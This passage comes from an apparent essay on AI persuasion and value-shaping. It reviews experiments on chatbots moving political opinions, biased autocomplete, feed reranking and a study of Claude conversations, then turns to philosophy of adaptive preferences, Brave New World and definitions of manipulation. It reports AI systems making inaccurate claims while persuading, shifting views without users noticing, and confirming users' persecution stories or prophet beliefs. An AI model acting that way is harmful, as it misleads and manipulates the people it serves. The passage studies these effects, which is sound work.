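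Many of the AI systems' claims were false. An automated check, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of claims across all the conversations as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining every feature that increased persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who started out opposed, but that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

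The models' false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the paper's senior authors, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The inaccuracies probably arose because a model under pressure to keep producing facts runs short of true ones. If so, an honest and very well-informed AI could be just as persuasive without misleading anyone, which is roughly how the Culture's defenders picture the Minds.

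### Matches against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with five groups of human persuaders. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in points |
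|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructions to argue with facts | About 12.9 |

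The human debaters chose the issues by vote, and the best of them stood to win £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Even so, none of the 318 individual estimates for human persuaders was higher than the AI average. Among people who began by opposing a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

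Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It produced about 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

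The restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims at once, so the researchers could not tell which mattered most. They also could not tell why more claims persuade people. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The last possibility is the most worrying, because it would mean that people were responding to the number of arguments rather than their content.

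The participants were poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no connection with whether participants felt that their partner had lied. Feeling well informed after such a conversation is not evidence of being well informed.

AI also affected how much people donated. In a further experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a control group, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. The sums were tiny, though, and all the conversations were in text between strangers. Canvassers may do better when they can speak to people, and a friend may do better than a canvasser or an AI.

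### Voters and candidates

People may hold a choice of candidate more firmly than an opinion on a policy. Lin and colleagues published another set of experiments in *Nature* in December 2025, in which AI models argued for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, before the 2024 presidential election, some models argued for Donald Trump and others for Kamala Harris.

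Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that chatbots shifted voters' views of presidential candidates by two to three points, and that about a third of the shift remained after a month. People who opposed a candidate moved the most. An effect this small makes sense, since most voters have already heard a great deal about both candidates by the time of a presidential election. Two points could still decide a close race, but only if a campaign could get enough voters to finish the conversation and their views did not shift back before they voted.

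Nature Asia (2025) reports that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This makes the result harder to apply to a real campaign, where a chatbot might hide its purpose. It also shows that knowing about a persuasion attempt does not fully protect people from it. Vargiu and Nai added that the models could spread inaccuracies unevenly between the two sides even when instructed to stay truthful.

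### How long the effect lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants in the 2025 British experiments had kept between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift one month after their conversations with GPT-4o. The longest follow-up was in the later contest with human experts, where Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

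These results describe a single conversation, while a citizen of the Culture talks to Minds for centuries. As a simple model of repeated influence, suppose someone has one conversation a month, each conversation moves them nine points in the same direction, and 40 per cent of the total shift survives each month. The shift eventually alternates between 15 points just after a conversation and 6 points just before the next. If the conversations stop, it falls below one point within three months, so in this model the shaping has to be continued to last.

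The ten-month survey suggests that the model is too simple. If 60 per cent of the effect faded every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but nearly two points remained. The arguments may have changed some people's views permanently. If every conversation left two lasting points, ten would produce a lasting shift of 20 points, which would remain after the shaper stopped.

The difference matters for the test of living outside, because a citizen who moved away would keep any lasting effects. Existing evidence can't decide between the two, because it comes from different experiments with different models, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future work. Repeated conversations might also become less persuasive as people get bored or run out of new arguments to hear.

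### Influence that people do not notice

An AI can also influence people without openly arguing with them. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes a study in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant that suggested text favouring one side. They were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

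*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, covering issues such as the death penalty, standardised testing in education and voting rights for people with felony convictions. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not realise that the suggestions were biased. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, called it "the subtlest of manipulations" in an interview for the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

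The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, an eighth of the scale and about as much as the chatbots achieved by arguing. According to the same summary, people's attitudes moved even when they rejected the suggested text, and warnings about possible bias made little difference. If so, reading the suggestions may be enough to bring one side's reasons to mind, and the shift does not come only from people defending what they have just written.

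The warnings were a weak version of the disclosure test, because people learned from them that an AI may be biased but not exactly what it had done to them. People who keep a view after a warning may be unable to tell which of their thoughts came from the AI. Participants took the surveys right after the writing task, so these experiments do not show how long the shift lasts.

### Hostility towards opponents

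A society might have less political conflict if its members stopped hating one another, even if they still disagreed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested part of this idea on the social network X during the 2024 US presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Over ten days, a language model identified posts in 1,256 people's feeds that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or animosity towards the other party. The researchers reranked the feeds so that some participants saw more of these posts and others saw fewer.

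People who saw less of this material became less hostile to the other party, and those who saw more became more hostile. The experiment did not need X's cooperation because a browser plugin reordered the feed on each participant's own computer. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) notes that earlier research on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta helped run and paid for, had found no such link. The new result may be specific to X, to an election season or to this kind of post. Ten days is also too short to tell whether people would stay calmer or just get used to a milder feed.

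A Mind might work more like this than like a chatbot that argues, because the experiment changed what people came across without anyone having to win an argument. The participants had agreed to take part, but whoever controls the order of the feed could do the same thing to millions of people who had not, without addressing any of them.

Hostility can also fall without opinions changing. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, built an assistant that suggested messages to people arguing about politics online. Users could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion. When one person had the assistant, their partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express and argue for their views, but their positions on policy did not change. An AI that reduced hostility in this way would not need to shape what anyone wanted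 from politics.

Google DeepMind's 2024 "Habermas machine" was designed to help people find agreement. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that political decisions get their legitimacy from free discussion. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion, and the AI drafted a statement it predicted the whole group could support, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. But people can endorse the same statement because it persuaded them or because its wording suits several positions. A mediator that chooses the wording also has some power over what the group agrees on.

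### Whether everyone would end up thinking alike

An AI can change people's opinions without making them more alike. If two people rate a policy at 30 and 70, and a chatbot moves each of them up by ten points, they end up at 40 and 80, still 40 points apart. Their views come closer together only if the person further from the chatbot's position moves more.

A single AI system arguing for the same side with everybody would tend to reduce the variety of opinion. In the 2025 British experiments, the estimated effect of the most persuasive system was much larger among people who began by disagreeing than among participants as a whole, partly because people who already agree have less room to move. If a person who started at 30 moved up by 26.5 points and a person who started at 70 moved up by only 5, the gap between them would shrink from 40 points to 18.5.

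Opinions would become more uniform if most people relied on AI systems that all leaned the same way. The experiments instead covered a politically balanced set of positions, so the models pushed some people left and others right. Rival campaigns with equally good chatbots might cancel each other out or drive their respective supporters further apart.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build these systems could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every citizen and campaign had equal access. Having several AI persuaders protects variety only if they disagree with each other. This resembles BorisTheBrave's suspicion about the Culture, where there are many Minds but nearly all of them hold the same basic values.

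### Ordinary conversations

Most of these experiments tested deliberate attempts to influence people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined everyday use, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Anthropic employs several of the researchers, and another version of Claude did the rating. To protect users' privacy, the researchers worked from automated ratings and summaries. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the ratings fell within one severity level of a human's.

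The team looked for conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, value judgments or actions. It rated the potential for distorted value judgments as severe if a user systematically handed their moral judgments over to the AI, for example by saying that they trusted only its ethical guidance. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe kinds, but it appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about society and culture, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

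The researchers also searched for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting having sent a message that the AI had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 2,000 and of distorted actions in about one in 5,500. They found no cases of distorted value judgments, but the search could have missed them because it relied on users expressing regret or resentment, and someone whose values had changed completely would have nothing to regret. Sharma and colleagues warn that a lack of visible signs does not show that nothing happened. They could also see only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed a change that built up over months.

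When distorted beliefs were a risk, the AI had most often encouraged a belief that the user already held. It confirmed some users' elaborate stories about persecution and told others that they really were prophets. Reinforcing people's existing beliefs would probably make them more different from one another, whereas the critics of the Culture fear that a Mind that wanted peace would lead people towards the same beliefs.

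But in separate data from users who chose to give feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of people who give feedback may have changed. The approval ratings show that a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that an AI has left their judgment intact, and the same problem arises with the contentment of the Culture's citizens.

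### Deep values, childhood and generations

The persuasion experiments measured opinions on policies and candidates, which can change while a person's values stay the same. Somebody who cares about poor families might turn against a tax after learning that it falls mostly on those families. The success of factual arguments and the weakness of moral reframing suggest that much of the change happened without a change in values, but the experiments did not measure participants' values before and after. An AI may also be able to change values by methods that take longer than a nine-minute chat.

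We can also learn little about children from the two sets of British experiments, because the participants were adults who already had a language, an education and decades of exposure to other people's opinions. The Culture's suspected methods start in childhood. A child who learns Marain and grows up with a Mind for a teacher has no earlier views to drift back to, so the fading that protects adults might not happen. To test this properly, researchers would have to assign children at random to different AI teachers and follow them into adulthood. That would take about 20 years, and few parents or ethics committees would allow it.

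Shaping views over generations is even harder to study, because the people who grew up under an AI's influence would then raise the next generation. If each generation's average view moved by two points and children started where their parents had finished, these small changes would add up to 40 points over 20 generations, even though no single generation would notice much. But the change might stall if children rebelled. The longest follow-up in the persuasion experiments lasted ten months, far too short to show which would happen.

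Even for adults, the experiments could overstate or understate AI's power to change political views. They may overstate it because paid participants read arguments that most people would ignore, usually with nobody arguing the other side. But they leave out most of what a Mind could do. A chatbot in an experiment doesn't choose your school, run your news or know your friends, and you can stop using it when the survey ends.

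## Whether satisfying engineered wants makes a life go well

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person. One popular measure of it is whether people get what they want. But a shaper can raise someone's score by changing what they want, without giving them anything.

Suppose Mara wants ten things and gets eight of them. Tess, who grew up in a society that shaped her wants, wants only five things and gets all five. Tess has satisfied a larger share of her wants, but Mara has satisfied more of them.

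### Counting satisfied wants

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division of theories into three kinds: hedonist, desire and objective-list.

A hedonist would ask only how the two lives feel. If Mara's two disappointments make her miserable, Tess is probably better off. If Mara rarely thinks about them and enjoys having more to pursue, she may be better off.

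According to objective-list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. So it matters which five wants the shaper left Tess with, since friendship and knowledge would be worth more than five kinds of dessert. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) suggests that the bad things might include being deceived, manipulated or deprived of liberty or dignity. If so, the shaping may have harmed Tess even if she never learns of it.

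Desire theories have the most trouble with this case. Parfit describes a simple way to score a life, which adds points for each fulfilled desire and subtracts points for each unfulfilled one, with stronger desires counting for more. If all the wants are equally strong, Mara scores 8 − 2 = 6 and Tess scores 5. If an unmet want subtracts 1.5 times as much as a met want adds, they tie at 5, and if it subtracts more than that, Tess scores higher.

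| What a shaper does to Mara | Wants | Satisfied | Share | Satisfied minus unsatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 8 | 80% | 6 |
| Removes the two unmet wants | 8 | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| Also removes three met wants, as with Tess | 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| Leaves a single met want | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Removes the two unmet wants and adds 20 easy ones | 28 | 28 | 100% | 28 |

The share is 100 per cent even when the shaper leaves Mara with a single want, so it is a poor guide to whether shaping helped her. The net score is a better guide because it falls when she loses wants she could satisfy. But a shaper can raise the score as high as they like by adding wants that are easy to satisfy.

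In Parfit's best-known objection to this kind of scoring, someone offers to improve your life by making you addicted to a drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection, which is neither pleasant nor painful, and you will always have enough of the drug. The rest of your day will go on as before. You would rather not be addicted, and you will always mildly regret it. If the regret lowered your lifetime score by 100 points and each injection raised it by one, your score would be higher than without the addiction after 101 mornings. Parfit finds it implausible that this would make your life better.

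Ignoring desires that people would prefer not to have doesn't solve the problem. Someone in great pain would prefer not to have the desire to escape it, yet that desire surely counts. Parfit thinks it is more plausible to count only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. The addict's global preference is not to be an addict, so the injections no longer count as making the addict's life go better.

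This works because the person with the needle leaves the addict's regret in place. A more thorough shaper would remove it. Most of us strongly want nobody to tamper with our wants, and Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* considers whether such meta-preferences could protect us. She answers that a shaper can avoid violating them by changing them first, starting with the highest. She imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates strong preferences for whatever is already the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, everyone attached to the machine would strongly want it to have died on a Tuesday.

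If the only aim is to satisfy as many preferences as possible, everyone should be attached to this machine. Zinke finds this conclusion counterintuitive, as most people probably would. She thinks the natural way to avoid it is to appeal to something like autonomy, but a theory that values only satisfied preferences has no obvious place for autonomy.

Asking whether Tess is glad to have her life won't settle the matter either. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, knowing you would be glad of either choice afterwards. If being glad showed that you had chosen the better evening, each evening would contradictorily be better than the other. He would instead compare how strong your preferences would have been in each case. That helps with ordinary evenings, but a shaper can also decide how strongly Tess prefers her own life.

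### The fox and the grapes

Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) introduces adaptive preferences with the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Richard Holton notes in his preface to a later edition that the fable is a slightly inaccurate illustration, because the fox is mistaken about the grapes. In a pure case of adaptive preference, he would know that they were sweet but stop wanting them.

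In the chapter "Sour grapes", Elster asks why satisfying wants should be the standard of justice when the available options may have shaped those wants. His example is the fox in the fable, who doesn't want the grapes because he can't get them. A utilitarian who counts only wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him, but it is hard to justify this by the fox's preference when being unable to get the grapes caused that preference.

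Holton finds two objections to utilitarianism in the book. First, if people's preferences can adapt without limit, any policy will satisfy them, so utilitarianism gives us no basis for choosing one. Second, even if the fox in the fable adapts to going without the grapes, he would have been better off with them.

The first objection matters a great deal for anyone as powerful as a Mind. The residents in the parkland example could have learned to want 5 per cent parkland or 50, and they would have been completely satisfied with whichever they had learned to want. A Mind that can produce any want therefore can't choose between societies by asking which one will give people what they want. It needs a separate view of what is good for them, and the residents might reasonably ask where it got that view.

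Elster objects to only some ways of fitting one's wants to the world. He regards it as rational character planning when a Stoic or a Buddhist decides to want less and then works at it. In the fox's case, a psychological drive changes what he wants "behind his back". Tess's case differs from both because someone else planned her character.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum use the idea of adaptive preferences to criticise how people measure poverty and inequality. People who have had few options all their lives may report that they are satisfied with very little. A government that relied on those reports would have least reason to help the people who had most completely given up hope. Sen and Nussbaum therefore look at people's capabilities, what they are able to do and be. For them, a preference is adaptive in the worrying sense if limited options have led someone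 to settle for something worse, whereas Elster is mainly concerned with how the preference formed.

### When adapting is reasonable

Adapting to circumstances is often sensible. Zinke gives the example of a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't fix. A loving parent might try to interest her in painting or sport, or introduce her to punk. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the test is whether the person endorses them on reflection. Someone who gives up on a musical career and, on reflection, is glad to be a painter has not fooled herself as the fox did.

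Many of the Culture's citizens would probably pass Bruckner's test, since they are well educated and have centuries to think. But whoever shapes their wants could also influence what they find convincing when they reflect. Bruckner accepts that some kinds of reflection are not good enough, but he thinks requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes raises a different objection, which concerns how people use the idea of adaptive preferences against disabled people. Many disabled people say they are content with their bodies, and others dismiss this as adaptation to a bad situation. Barnes replies that the dismissal assumes disability is bad for people, which is the point in dispute. Other critics have made similar complaints about Western writers who call the wants of women in poor countries adaptive and use this as a reason not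 to listen to them. Barnes's reply also applies to the Culture. A critic who calls its citizens' lack of interest in power adaptive still has to show that having little power is bad for them.

Zinke suggests satisfying the preferences people already have and changing them only when they can't be satisfied, either because they are unrealistic or because they conflict. This rule would allow some preference change without requiring everyone to use the machine. In one of her examples, a couple can afford only one honeymoon and disagree about whether to go to the sea or the mountains. She thinks a friend should try to change their preferences so that they agree.

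The rule would let a Mind change almost any political want, because political conflict consists largely of wants that people can't all satisfy together. The honeymoon example also leaves out alternatives that don't require changing what anyone wants. The couple could take turns or toss a coin, just as the three residents could vote or move to separate habitats.

### Contentment in a machine

A thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974 has led some philosophers to reject the idea that feeling satisfied is enough for a life to go well. He imagined a machine that gives people any experience they desire. They would feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. When Weijers (2013) put Nozick's scenario to students in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of 79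 preferred reality. Philosophers have often treated this preference as a decisive objection to hedonism.

Later surveys made the reaction harder to interpret. Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine they were already in a machine and could leave. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) reports that 87 per cent preferred to stay if their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent did even if they were really millionaires in Monaco. Many people may therefore refuse to enter the machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers tried to reduce this bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. About 55 per cent said he should choose the machine.

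Rowland replied that someone can value reality and still choose the machine if it offers far more pleasure. When he made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality for the stranger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* criticises him for not letting participants answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Indifferent participants would also have split roughly evenly between the two lives. His study is good evidence that people value contact with reality, but it can't show how much they value it, because the stranger gave up no happiness by living in reality.

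Philosophers do not seem to be much better judges of these cases. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2018) presents evidence against the view that their training protects them from such biases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality in the study had misimagined the scenario in some way, compared with 39 per cent of other people.

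The experience machine is also a loose analogy for the Culture, since most citizens' friends and concerts are real. A closer analogy is a pill that makes people happier without replacing the world around them. Hindriks and Douven tested both and found that 53 per cent would take the pill, but only 29 per cent would enter the machine. If the illusion bothers people, much of their objection doesn't apply to a society that shapes its members' wants but leaves them in the real world.

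Status quo bias affects judgments about value shaping too. A reader may recoil from becoming like Tess because they are attached to their current wants. Tess would probably recoil from becoming like the reader for the same reason, so neither reaction is strong evidence about whose life is better.

The philosopher Wayne Sumner bases well-being on people's satisfaction with their own lives, but he requires that satisfaction to be informed and autonomous. It must not rest on mistakes that would change their verdict if they discovered them, and it must reflect their own values. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* illustrates theories of this kind with a woman who is happy but lacks well-being, because her happiness rests on the false belief that her husband adores her.

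Sumner's first condition, that contentment be informed, gives a good reason to use the disclosure test on Tess. If learning how she came to want what she wants would make her dissatisfied with her life, her contentment was not informed. Even if she passed the test, she might fail the second condition, that contentment be autonomous, though it is hard to say whether someone shaped from birth can be autonomous.

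### The Controller and the Savage

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) contains the classic argument about engineered contentment. The World State grows people in bottles, divides them into castes and conditions each caste from infancy to like its work. A drug called soma removes any remaining unhappiness. Near the end of the book, Mustapha Mond, one of the World State's ten rulers, debates John, known as the Savage, who grew up on a reservation outside the World State and has read Shakespeare.

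In *Brave New World*, Mustapha Mond makes a better case for the World State than people tend to remember. He says its citizens are safe, well off, free of disease and unafraid of death, and that "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get". He argues that truth and beauty are no use when anthrax bombs are falling, and that people gave up older freedoms after the Nine Years' War because they were willing to accept almost any control in return for peace.

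Mond admits that the State keeps this peace by suppressing great art, because tragedy needs instability, and by restricting science, because any discovery might upset the social order. He understands the loss because he was a gifted physicist himself. When his research became too independent, he had to choose between exile and the chance to become a Controller, and he gave up science to serve other people's happiness. Those who can't fit in go to islands, where they live among the most interesting people in the world.

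Mond also has evidence that people would not be happier with more freedom. The Controllers once settled Cyprus with 22,000 Alphas, the highest caste, and let them run it themselves. Nobody wanted to do the dull jobs, and within six years they were fighting a civil war that killed 19,000 of them. The survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. When Ireland tried a four-hour working day, people became restless and took more soma.

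When John says that the citizens have no nobility or heroism, Mond answers that these virtues are needed only when things have gone wrong, such as when there are wars or divided loyalties. When John calls the citizens degraded, Mond replies that they are degraded only if judged by values they don't share. John finally says that he would rather have God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin than comfort. Mond tells him that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, along with the right to grow old, go hungry, catch typhoid and live in constant fear of tomorrow, and John says that he claims all of these rights.

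The experiments are the weakest part of Mond's case, because in both of them the State tested whether people could do without arrangements it had conditioned them to need. The Alphas on Cyprus had been conditioned for life at the top of a hierarchy, so their failure shows little about people with a different upbringing. The Irish workers had learned to enjoy work, consumption and soma, and nobody had taught them what to do with free time.

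His question about standards is harder to answer. Hedonists, and anyone else who counts only the wants people actually have, must accept much of his case. An objective-list theorist can reply that knowledge and the development of their abilities are good for people whatever they want. That reply is most convincing for the lowest caste, the Epsilons, because the State damages their brains before birth to make them content to operate lifts.

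John is not a neutral judge either, because his values come from Shakespeare and from the reservation's religion, with its rituals of pain. He ends by whipping himself and taking his own life, which doesn't refute what he says but makes it hard to recommend his life over an ordinary citizen's.

People in the Culture largely avoid the choice Mond assumes they must make between comfort and everything else John wants. They are healthy and safe, but they also have science and serious music, and anyone who wants danger can look for it. Machines do the work, so nobody is stunted to fit a job. They have most of what John asks for, except perhaps a freedom that includes deciding how the society is run.

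### Contentment without power

The usual worry about adaptive preferences is that contentment hides deprivation. The Culture's citizens are healthy and well educated, and it's hard to find any material deprivation among them, but they may have adapted to having little power. Gurgeh complains about this, though most citizens don't seem to mind.

Some of this powerlessness comes from the size of the population. By Banks's figures, a full Orbital holds about 50 billion people, so an equal share of the decisions there would be one part in 50 billion. A voter in a country with 50 million voters has a thousand times as much. Even without the Minds, an individual citizen would have almost no effect on large decisions, but the Minds may have taken the citizens' power as a group to run their own society.

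The kind of power a citizen might have wanted also matters. Not everyone can rule over everyone else, so an unshaped population that longed to rule would be full of frustrated people. Removing that longing would be like removing Mara's two unmet wants. But many people can share in governing, so removing the wish to do so could be like removing some of her met wants. By Parfit's net score, she would then be worse off even though she felt no loss.

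The Minds could reply that humans governing beside superintelligent machines could never have much influence, so the wish to share in government was always unrealistic. But how much influence humans could have depends partly on how much power the Minds are willing to hand over. If the Minds keep the power and also teach people not to want it, they are removing a wish that they helped make unrealistic.

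A hedonist would see no loss in having little power unless it makes life duller. Heath thinks it might, since he describes people in the Culture who feel useless and turn to Contact for a purpose. For Sumner, much depends on whether citizens know how little they decide. Their contentment is informed if they know this and are content anyway, but not if they think their votes decide things that the Minds have already settled.

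Objective-list theorists disagree about whether political power belongs on the list. Nussbaum includes the ability to take part effectively in political choices among her central capabilities. She values this ability whether or not people use it, so someone who could take part but would rather go to a party has lost nothing. The Culture does fairly well by this standard on local matters, since the residents of Masaq' overruled their Hub about the cable cars. It is less clear that citizens could take back control of an Orbital if they voted to.

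Parfit also describes a mixed view, on which a good life consists of worthwhile activities that the person strongly wants to be doing. On this view, uninterested citizens would gain little from being made to sit on committees unless they also came to care about governing, and a Mind that set out to make them care would be shaping them again.

If citizens can take power back whenever they like, their lack of interest in it is probably a small loss to them at most, and the other goods in their lives make up for it. If they can't, they are worse off by Nussbaum's standard, even if they don't mind. But it is still hard to argue that their lives go badly overall when they live for several centuries with friends, health and knowledge.

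## When shaping someone's values is manipulation

People are sometimes better off because somebody manipulated them. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) describes Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He may well be right to do it, but it would still have been better to find another way. So we can't tell from the good lives of the Culture's citizens whether the Minds manipulated them.

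In everyday speech, calling something manipulation condemns it. Most philosophers avoid defining manipulation as wrong, because they want to explain what is wrong with it by pointing to facts about the influence. They also want to allow exceptions. For example, an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden has probably not acted wrongly overall. On a common view, manipulation is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the presumption against it.

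### Five accounts

According to one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. A subliminal message saying "Drink Coke" would be a clear case if it could make people buy a drink, though such techniques work far less well than most people imagine. But the account misses nagging and guilt trips, which can be manipulative without switching off anyone's reasoning. If it is widened to include every influence that gives no good reason, it covers too much. Dressing up for a job interview would then count as manipulating the interviewer, since one smart outfit is weak evidence of what the person is like on other days.

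Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that manipulation is an attempt to make someone fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. One example is making a friend feel guilty about something she had every right to do. But this definition seems to miss a teenager who nags a parent into buying a phone, since the parent may have no false beliefs or misplaced feelings. Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) covers such cases by defining manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake, which includes giving in against their own better judgment. It isn't clear that everyone who gives in to pressure is making that mistake, though, since the parent might reasonably decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone.

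Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally affects someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides, in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. One way to do this is to lie, as when someone gets their partner to clean the house by inventing a visit from the partner's mother. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level may also be manipulating its customers, though perhaps with good justification. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it openly helps people make a better-informed choice.

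But some manipulation is open. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which Mike repeatedly tells his daughter Janice that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another of Klenk's examples, a man competing for a promotion drinks in front of his rival, a recovering alcoholic, and openly wants her to relapse. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator is usually trying to hide the strategy and failing. This could be true of many guilt trips, but the man at work isn't trying to hide his strategy.

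Klenk concludes that manipulation is careless influence, meaning that the manipulator wants a result and doesn't care whether the method shows the other person any reason for it. A designer who tests hundreds of phone notifications and keeps whichever brings users back most often would be manipulating those users in this sense, even if the designer never planned to mislead anyone.

In *Defining Manipulation*, the first chapter of his book *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2025) describes manipulation as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. One of his cases is a beach hotel that advertises rooms at $200 a night and leaves out $90 of compulsory fees. The hotel seems to fail his standard, because guests can't weigh a cost they haven't seen. His earlier test, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015), was whether an influence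 sufficiently engages the capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Fewer harmless influences count as manipulation under the newer wording. A hug, for example, may comfort someone without engaging their capacity for deliberation, but it doesn't usually disrespect that capacity.

Sunstein doubts that a single definition can cover all manipulation. Cohen (2025) goes further, arguing that calling an influence manipulation compares it to operating a machine, and that this comparison can fit more or less well. It fits better when, for example, the influence is hard to see through or exploits a psychological weakness. He also denies that manipulation is inherently bad, since people constantly use mild forms of it to put one another at ease. *Manipulation: A Debate* (De Marco and Davies) announced an exchange between Noggle and Cohen for the September 2026 issue of the *Journal of Practical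 Ethics*, with comments from four other philosophers due in March 2027.

Barnhill suggests proceeding without an agreed definition of manipulation by finding the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is objectionable.

### Comparing the means of shaping

The accounts give different verdicts on the ways in which Minds might shape their citizens.

| Means | Does it bypass reason? | Does it induce a mistake? | Is it hidden, and does it exploit weaknesses? | Is it careless about reasons? | Does it disrespect deliberation? |
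|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes chosen before birth | Yes | Only if they cause errors | Unclear | Depends on the trait | Unclear |
| A designed language | Partly | Only if it encourages errors | Possibly, if its purpose is secret | Not if it helps people see reasons | Not if speakers can question it |
| Schooling | Drill does, argument doesn't | If teachers mislead pupils | Rarely | If pupils only have to agree | Not if it teaches them to think |
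| Absorbing entertainment | Often | If people continue against their better judgment | If the designers hide how it hooks people | If it only has to hold attention | Probably, if it is addictive |
| Conversation with a Mind | Not if it argues | Not if it gives a fair picture | Unclear | Depends how it picks arguments | Unclear |

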